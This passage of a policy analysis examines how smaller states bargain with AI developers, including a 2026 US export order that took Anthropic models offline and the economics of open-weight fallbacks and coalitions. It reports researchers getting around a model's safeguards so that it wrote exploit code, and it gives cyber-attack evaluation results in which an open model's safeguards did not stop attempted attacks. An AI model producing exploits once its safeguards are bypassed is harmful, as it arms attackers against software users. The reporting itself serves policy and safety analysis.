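The market figures are populations unless the table says otherwise. Where a company itself withheld a product, the restriction is the company's own.

| Case | Demand | Market | Restriction | Company's response | Reach of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Stop sexualised deepfakes | 285 million | 3 weeks | Written plan for safeguards | Local promises, after a worldwide limit |
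| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | The same | 35 million | 12 days | Assurances | The same |
| Philippines and Grok, 2026 | The same | 115 million | 5 days | Pledge to remove features | Local |
| India and Grok, 2026 | Remove images, audit Grok | 1.4 billion | None | Removed posts and accounts | Particular posts and accounts |
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy rights, age check | 59 million | 4 weeks | Notices, objection form, age check | Partly Italy, partly Europe |
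| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Protect users' data | 52 million | About 10 weeks, new downloads only | Changed data handling | Mostly local |
| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | Stop training on personal data | 210 million | About 2 months, on data use | Notices and easier objections | Local |
| India's AI advisory, 2024 | Permission before release | 1.4 billion | None | Government dropped the demand | None |
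| UAE and BlackBerry, 2010 | Access to messages | 500,000 users | None | Undisclosed agreement | Undisclosed |
| Saudi Arabia and BlackBerry, 2010 | Access to messages | 700,000 users | A few hours | Undisclosed agreement | Undisclosed |
| India and BlackBerry, 2010–13 | Access to messages and email | 1 million users | None | Opened Messenger, refused corporate email | Local |
| Brazil and X, 2024 | Suspend accounts, name representative | 20 million users | Almost 6 weeks | Complied | Local |
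| Canada and Meta, from 2023 | Pay for news | 40 million | News removed for over 2 years | Refused | Local |
| EU and Llama, 2024–25 | Comply with EU rules | 450 million | Models withheld | Held back some models | Local |

Market size predicts the outcomes poorly. The United Arab Emirates reached an agreement over BlackBerry, which had 500,000 users there, while Meta withheld models from the EU, a much larger market. The cases are too few and too varied to support a statistical conclusion, but several pairs differ in only a few respects, and comparing those is more informative.

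In its dispute with the Indian government, RIM gave access to Messenger, where it controlled the encryption, but refused access to corporate email, which would have required redesigning a product sold worldwide. Google and Meta responded differently to the same Canadian law because news was worth more to Google. Both comparisons fit the earlier decision rule.

A narrow demand is easier to meet and to check. X could count the posts it removed for India, and an auditor could confirm where the card networks stored Indian payment data. India's advisory on untested models, by contrast, set no clear standard for developers to meet. But complying with a narrow demand can still do harm, as it would have done to RIM's corporate customers.

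Public anger probably helped states put pressure on xAI over Grok, since other companies and many politicians also condemned the images and xAI could not easily defend them. It made less difference elsewhere. RIM negotiated over surveillance with little public pressure to comply, and Meta kept Canadian news off its networks despite public anger during the fires.

A credible threat matters most when the company doubts that the government will act. Brazil had to block X before Musk complied, whereas the Emirates only had to set a firm date for restricting access. India got X to delete Grok images without blocking either service, but it had a long record of threatening to remove X's safe harbour. Brazilians could also use Bluesky instead of X, and Indonesians could use other companies' chatbots instead of Grok.

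Several governments used this leverage for surveillance or control of speech. In the BlackBerry cases, governments tried to read private messages, and India issued its advisory after a chatbot gave a politically embarrassing answer. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered particular Grok outputs blocked, according to Sun. Brazil's orders against X are more disputed, because supporters saw them as protecting democracy and critics saw them as censorship. A company that adds a safeguard under threat of a block may therefore expect another government to demand access to conversations or a ban on criticism, which raises its estimate of P, the cost of similar demands from elsewhere.

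In 2026 the United States used its power over a company based there to change a frontier release, and no deployer state in the table obtained anything comparable. The export-control order took Anthropic's two strongest models offline in June, after Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (Associated Press, 2026). When the restrictions ended, one model became widely available, but Anthropic restored the more powerful one only to American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI also limited the release of its new model at the administration's request.

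### What the public record leaves out

Private bargaining may have produced better or worse results than the public cases suggest. A developer that adds a filter after a minister's call has no reason to announce it, and when a government decides not to make a threat, there is no case to count.

Suppose governments make 100 demands. Companies privately meet 50, governments privately drop 30, and the other 20 become public disputes, of which companies concede 10. The success rate among public disputes is 50 percent, but the true rate is 60 percent. If companies had privately met only 10 demands and governments had dropped 70, the public record would be the same, but the true rate would be 20 percent.

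Even when companies publicly agree to a government's requests, it can be hard to tell why. In September 2026, Meta and the games company Roblox agreed to age verification, parental controls, faster removal of harmful content and closer cooperation with the police in the Philippines, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta, Roblox agree to child-safety measures sought by Philippines* (2026). The Philippine ban on Grok eight months earlier may have made the government's requests more persuasive. But both companies were also under pressure over child safety in many other countries and may have already planned some of the changes.

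Governments are also more likely to threaten a block when they expect the company to give in, so the success rate in known disputes is a poor guide to whether a harder demand would work. That rate also leaves out cases where a company never launches a product in a small country. These would count as failures, but no one can list them because companies rarely explain why they stayed out.

Grok was an unusually favourable case for governments. Vergnolle attributes its missing guardrails to a choice to prioritise speed, edginess and market value, and cites claims that xAI had failed to adopt safeguards standard in the industry. Governments were asking xAI to do what its competitors already did, so xAI could copy working examples and its users could switch to rivals. Neither would be possible if governments demanded a safeguard that no developer had built.

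## Dependence on foreign supply and the case for joint action

A deployer state's threat to stop buying a model gives it leverage only while the model is still for sale. The developer can withdraw first, or its home government can order it to cut off foreign customers. The United States gave such an order in June 2026, and customers' contracts abroad did not protect them.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

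Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has heavy safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Outlook Business reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

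Customers who reached the models through a cloud platform also lost access. Amazon's cloud division announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (Reuters, *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). A Singapore bank with an Amazon contract, servers in Singapore and full audit rights would still have lost Fable that weekend. Its rights against the cloud company would not have helped, because the order bound the developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that customers usually have no contractual remedy for this kind of withdrawal. Anthropic's older models kept working, so a bank still using one of those would have been unaffected.

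Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could turn the model into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method led the model to identify some vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same.

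According to Rozenshtein, the order was also the first use of export controls against access to an AI model. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic obeyed before any court could rule, so the legal doubts did not help foreign customers in the meantime.

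The government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, though cloud platform customers had to wait a little longer. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

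By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access to new models, staff to help with their tests, and computing capacity. Programmers in India got the new classifier and its false alarms, although their government had not asked for it.

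The earlier decision rule explains why Anthropic moved so fast. A company can give up one foreign market, but it can't easily leave the country where its staff, offices and most of its customers are. V was therefore close to the value of the whole business, and p was close to one. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would have disliked an open quarrel with the administration.

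Cutting off foreign customers also costs the United States money, since about a third of Anthropic's revenue comes from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that this makes withdrawal commercially unattractive, but note that the government overrode that commercial interest in June.

### Seeking access to Mythos

Some foreign governments had been asking for more access to Anthropic's models just before they lost access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners a preview of Mythos, a model that Anthropic said had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Any country without the model had to worry that attackers would get a similar one before its banks and power companies could fix their software.

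India sought early access to Mythos in talks with the American government and, separately, with Anthropic at the company's headquarters (Free Press Journal, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). On 2 June Anthropic offered the model to another 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). India was among the countries, but new organisations first had to pass Anthropic's security checks (Business Today, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

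*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department's order came less than two weeks after the expansion. Some early users did keep the older preview version.

A government that is asking for access to a model is in a weak position to threaten to ban it. India might want Anthropic to repair a safeguard in Marathi and also want its banks to have Mythos. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that India would not risk access to Mythos to get the safeguard repaired, and so lower its estimate of p. India's position improves once its banks have had access for some time and a rival offers a similar model, because India then has less to lose.

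The US government's review of new models could make other countries' access to them depend on good relations with Washington. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit new models to the government before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the review, because the invitation is backed by the threat of export controls. OpenAI released its next model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. At the G7, there was talk of a "trusted partners" scheme for certain countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that this will increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

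### Trade threats against digital rules

The United States can also retaliate through trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he believed discriminated against American technology companies.

India had already faced such a threat. In 2021 the US Trade Representative found that India's 2 percent tax on foreign online sellers was discriminatory. It prepared a 25 percent tariff on about $119 million of Indian goods, then suspended it to allow negotiations. India ended that tax in 2024. It abolished a separate 6 percent tax on online advertising in April 2025, while it was trying to avoid Trump's new tariffs. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to negotiate digital trade rules, which could limit what India later asks of AI developers.

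Malaysia gave up more in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. It promised not to make American social media and cloud companies pay part of their local revenue into a domestic fund, and not to demand source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. It also agreed to consult Washington before signing any digital trade agreement that would jeopardise essential American interests. Requiring developers to provide test results looks compatible with these promises, but a requirement to provide training records would be easier to attack as a demand for proprietary knowledge.

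The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The UAE still relies on American chips, so the United States can reopen the terms whenever the UAE needs more.

Retaliation is still uncertain in any one case. Malaysia blocked Grok three months after signing its agreement, and Indonesia did so while still negotiating one. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. This removed his quickest way to impose tariffs, although other trade laws remain. The disputes over India's taxes and Malaysia's fund were about money. A rule that makes every bank test its AI takes no revenue from American companies, so it is a less obvious target for retaliation.

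But even a small risk of retaliation can outweigh a modest benefit. Suppose a compulsory test report would save a country's banks $20 million, and American tariffs imposed in retaliation would cost its exporters $1 billion. A 2 percent chance of those tariffs would cancel the benefit.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht starts from the strength of the American position. He thinks AI safety advocates should stop using other countries' laws to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI.

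First, he doubts that it works. The EU has made the most serious attempt, and he considers the safety chapter of its Code of Practice well designed. But he expects that as soon as a rule becomes burdensome, a developer will enlist the American administration against it. That leaves disclosure, and he is unsure how much the European rules add to what California's frontier AI law already requires.

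Leicht also thinks the attempt does damage. Governments now have to fear outright retaliation, and American voters and officials come to see AI safety as a foreign project, which makes safety rules harder to pass in the one country that could enforce them. He also objects to governments using their limited leverage over the United States on "frontier regulation to benefit the world" when their own economies and security need it. He would rather they prepare for AI misuse, for example by funding defensive technology, and protect their workers' incomes.

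One answer to Leicht is that most rules in deployer states concern the use of AI rather than its development, a pattern Schwab and colleagues found in prohibitions. Leicht accepts this as a point of legal principle but considers it almost irrelevant in practice. He argues that if a company can neither abandon a market nor build a separate product for it, a condition of entry is in effect a rule about development.

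That reasoning fits the EU much better than Singapore. A developer could leave Singapore, but it could also meet most of the Monetary Authority's expectations with documents and a notice clause, without changing how it develops its models. Leicht's objection does not apply to bank-testing rules, but only because they require so little of the developer. It would apply in full if Singapore asked for a change to the model itself.

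Evidence conditions can also apply equally to all models, wherever they were built. A ministry can require the same security test from Anthropic, Mistral and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and the state has no frontier developer of its own to favour. This makes accusations of discrimination harder to sustain, whether in Washington or under the procurement rules described earlier. Neutral wording may not be enough if the rule applies only above a computing threshold, as Korea's Article 32 shows. A condition that covers every AI system a bank or ministry uses, whatever its size, is safer.

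Leicht's point about California is also a fair challenge to evidence conditions, because a government gains little by bargaining for reports that a developer already has to publish. Deployer states gain the most by asking for evidence that nobody else has requested, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in Marathi, which an Indian bank is unlikely to learn from a Californian disclosure.

The point about scarce leverage is harder to answer. Woodward and Rogoyski want deployer states to ask the United States for published criteria for restricting models, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for those who lose access. A finance minister whose country's banks lost access to Fable in June will probably put those requests ahead of a new safeguard. Some requests serve both access and safety, such as a contract clause requiring notice before a model is changed or withdrawn.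 However, Anthropic could not have honoured such a clause in June, because it received no notice itself.

Leicht is therefore persuasive about demands to retrain a model or delay its release, where a deployer state would face the most resistance and has the least to offer, but less so about requests for test results and notice of changes. Meeting those requests would put little burden on developers and help the buyer directly, and since June developers have been preparing much of the material for Washington anyway. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A central bank could ask for those scores with almost no extra work for the developer.

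### Open-weight models as a fallback

No government can switch off a model that a bank has downloaded and runs on its own computers. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones but good enough for much office work. A deployer state that can fall back on them would suffer less if it lost access to closed models, and could more credibly threaten to leave their developers.

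The gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", depends on the task. The premium is low for a bank assistant that answers questions about fees, because a model from last year is good enough. It is higher in cybersecurity, where a defender may face an attacker with a better model.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart measured the gap by testing the model's ability to attack software and networks. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

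| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gained full control of a browser component, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole network attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would not get this performance. Newer models of both kinds have since come out. The results still suggest that an open-weight model was an adequate substitute for a closed model in much routine defensive work, but a poor substitute in finding the most serious vulnerabilities.

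Running the model costs money, even though downloading it is free. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 such chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each, so 64 chips, enough for one organisation, would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. They estimate that a country would need tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to cover its government and critical infrastructure, plus tens of millions a year for people who can test and adapt models. The twenty banks in the earlier example together paid $100 million a year for a closed model, so a country like Singapore can afford a shared fallback, though it would be a heavy cost for a poorer country.

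The state also loses some oversight. When researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could update its classifier for every user at once. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. With an open-weight model, each bank has to install its own filters and monitor for misuse itself, and a criminal can download the same model and train the safeguards away. In the July tests, Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

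Threatening to switch to a model it can run itself gives a government less leverage over safety if that model has weaker safeguards. Suppose a ministry tells Anthropic that Claude's protection against cyber misuse is too weak and threatens to switch to Kimi K3. Anthropic would have good reason to doubt the threat, because Kimi K3's protection is weaker. The same threat is more believable in a dispute about price, data storage or notice of changes, where running its own copy gives the ministry what it wants.

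A fallback also has limited value against expensive demands. A country that supplies 0.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue accounts for about $500 million of the company's profit over three years. If a working fallback raised the chance of a ban from 10 to 30 percent, the expected loss from refusing would rise from $50 million to $150 million. That is still less than the $200 million cost of the safeguard, so the company would not build it.

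China could stop its companies from releasing their next models. The United States considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, which drew protests from American start-ups and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store copies of the models and keep enough computers to run them, because a download site or hosting service can close as suddenly as Fable did. But those computers mostly need American chips, so a Chinese model running on a Singaporean server would still depend partly on US government decisions.

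CEPA argues that the June order pushed European and Asian customers towards other suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will choose Chinese AI. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast in the following quarter, so customers did not leave en masse. They may have added a second supplier while keeping Anthropic, which would give them a better fallback without yet costing Anthropic much.

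### Five markets and one demand

Small states can also gain leverage by acting together. Suppose a developer has $480 million of profit at stake over three years in each of five countries, about the same as in Singapore, and thinks each country has a 10 percent chance of carrying out a ban. If it refuses one country's demand, its expected loss is $48 million.

The five could jointly demand the $200 million safeguard, or they could make a smaller demand, with their banking regulators all asking banks to obtain the same $15 million package of test results. If banks supply a fifth of the developer's profit in each country, $96 million is at stake in each, and the developer's expected loss from refusing one regulator is $9.6 million.

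| Countries taking part | Expected loss if banks may leave | Developer supplies the $15 million package | Expected loss if the whole market may close | Developer builds the $200 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.6 million | No | $48 million | No |
| 2 | $19.2 million | Yes | $96 million | No |
| 4 | $38.4 million | Yes | $192 million | No |
| 5 | $48 million | Yes | $240 million | Yes |

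No country can get either concession, the package or the safeguard, alone. Two countries are enough to get the package, so the other two would still receive it if three of the five dropped out, but getting the safeguard requires all five.

The calculation for the package assumes that all five regulators accept the same evidence. If each wanted its own tests, the developer would need to pay for five packages, or $75 million, and would refuse them all. Regulators can agree on a common list of tests without a treaty or a joint budget, and each can still decide what a bank must do with the results. This is probably the easiest form of joint action for financial supervisors, who already meet regularly in international bodies.

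It is much harder for the group to keep insisting on the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard would save each country $40 million in fraud, and taking part costs each $10 million in staff time and risk of American retaliation, so each gains $30 million if the group succeeds. If the developer then offers one member discounts and training worth $50 million to leave, that member is better off accepting.

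The developer can also expect to save money by making the offer. Once one country has left, the other four look less determined, and their banks can ask why they should risk losing a model that the neighbours will keep. If the developer now puts the chance of a ban at 5 percent, its expected loss from refusing the four is $96 million. Adding the $50 million bribe brings its total expected cost to $146 million, less than the $200 million the safeguard would cost. Each of the five countries can work this out beforehand, and the last to leave gets nothing, so each has a reason to approach the developer first.

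Adding a sixth country doesn't remove the temptation to stay out. Five would then be enough, and if the developer trained the safeguard into the model, all six would benefit. The country that stayed out would gain the full $40 million and pay nothing, so every member would prefer to be that country.

Test results don't create the same problem, because the developer can send them only to the regulators that asked for them. A country that leaves the group therefore loses the package. Divisible compliance limits how far one state's demands spread, but it also makes it easier to hold a group of states together.

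### Reciprocal purchasing and American reactions

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a way to increase what members lose by leaving. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would commit a fixed share of public purchasing in certain fields for a set period and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. Countries that contributed money, data or orders would get access to shared computing and models, and lose it if they stopped contributing. In the example, a member that would lose $30 million of shared computing by leaving would turn down the $50 million offer, because it would also lose its gain from the safeguard, for a total loss of $60 million.

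The proposal is meant to give these countries their own AI industry in robotics, transport and other physical systems, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars. That purpose differs from the safeguard in the example, but the proposal's members could attach common evidence conditions to the same purchases. EU public authorities alone buy about two trillion euros of goods, services and works a year. Little of that is AI, but the total shows how much purchasing governments could coordinate.

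Brookings expects American resistance even to a carefully framed group. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use security relationships to discourage members. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned them that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It was aimed at an AI organisation that China launched in July, but the wording could also cover a club of deployer states. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Singapore, India and the Emirates have joined Pax Silica, so the warning would matter to them.

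Some countries make things that American AI companies need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Winter-Levy considers such a position valuable in almost any future, mainly for securing continued access. Brookings warns against using it as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation a weaker group should avoid. Leicht discusses a more extreme plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, in which governments would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks the participating governments would be strongly tempted to defect.

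Coalitions in standards bodies, which Hacker and colleagues favour, carry less risk because no member has to threaten a ban or give up a discount. If the coalition wins a standard for testing language models, its members can put that standard into their tenders, and the main procurement treaty encourages buyers to use international standards where they exist. But a standard typically takes about three years to write, and developers replace their models every few months. The standard would therefore have to describe how to test and report rather than list particular attacks, which would be out of date before publication.

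### Using the European AI Office

A group of safety institutes could also give its findings to the European AI Office, which has powers the institutes lack. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the EU's rules on general-purpose models, or up to $2.4 billion on sales of $80 billion. A 2 percent chance of the maximum fine would cost the developer $48 million on average, as much as the threat of a ban from one of the five small countries. The small countries would not have to threaten anything themselves, so they would have less reason to fear retaliation.

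The Office may give little attention to a failure in Marathi alone, so the institutes should repeat a test in a few European languages before they send the results. The Office would probably also give more weight to a fault reported by five institutes than by one. If each institute tested its own languages with the same requests, the Office could see whether the fault came from a single translation or from the safeguard itself. Losing one institute would weaken the evidence, but the others could still submit their results, so the developer would gain little by paying any one of them to keep quiet.

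The Office might still decline to act, as Leicht's doubts about European enforcement suggest. If the Commission did require a repair to the model itself, users in the five countries would probably receive it along with European users.
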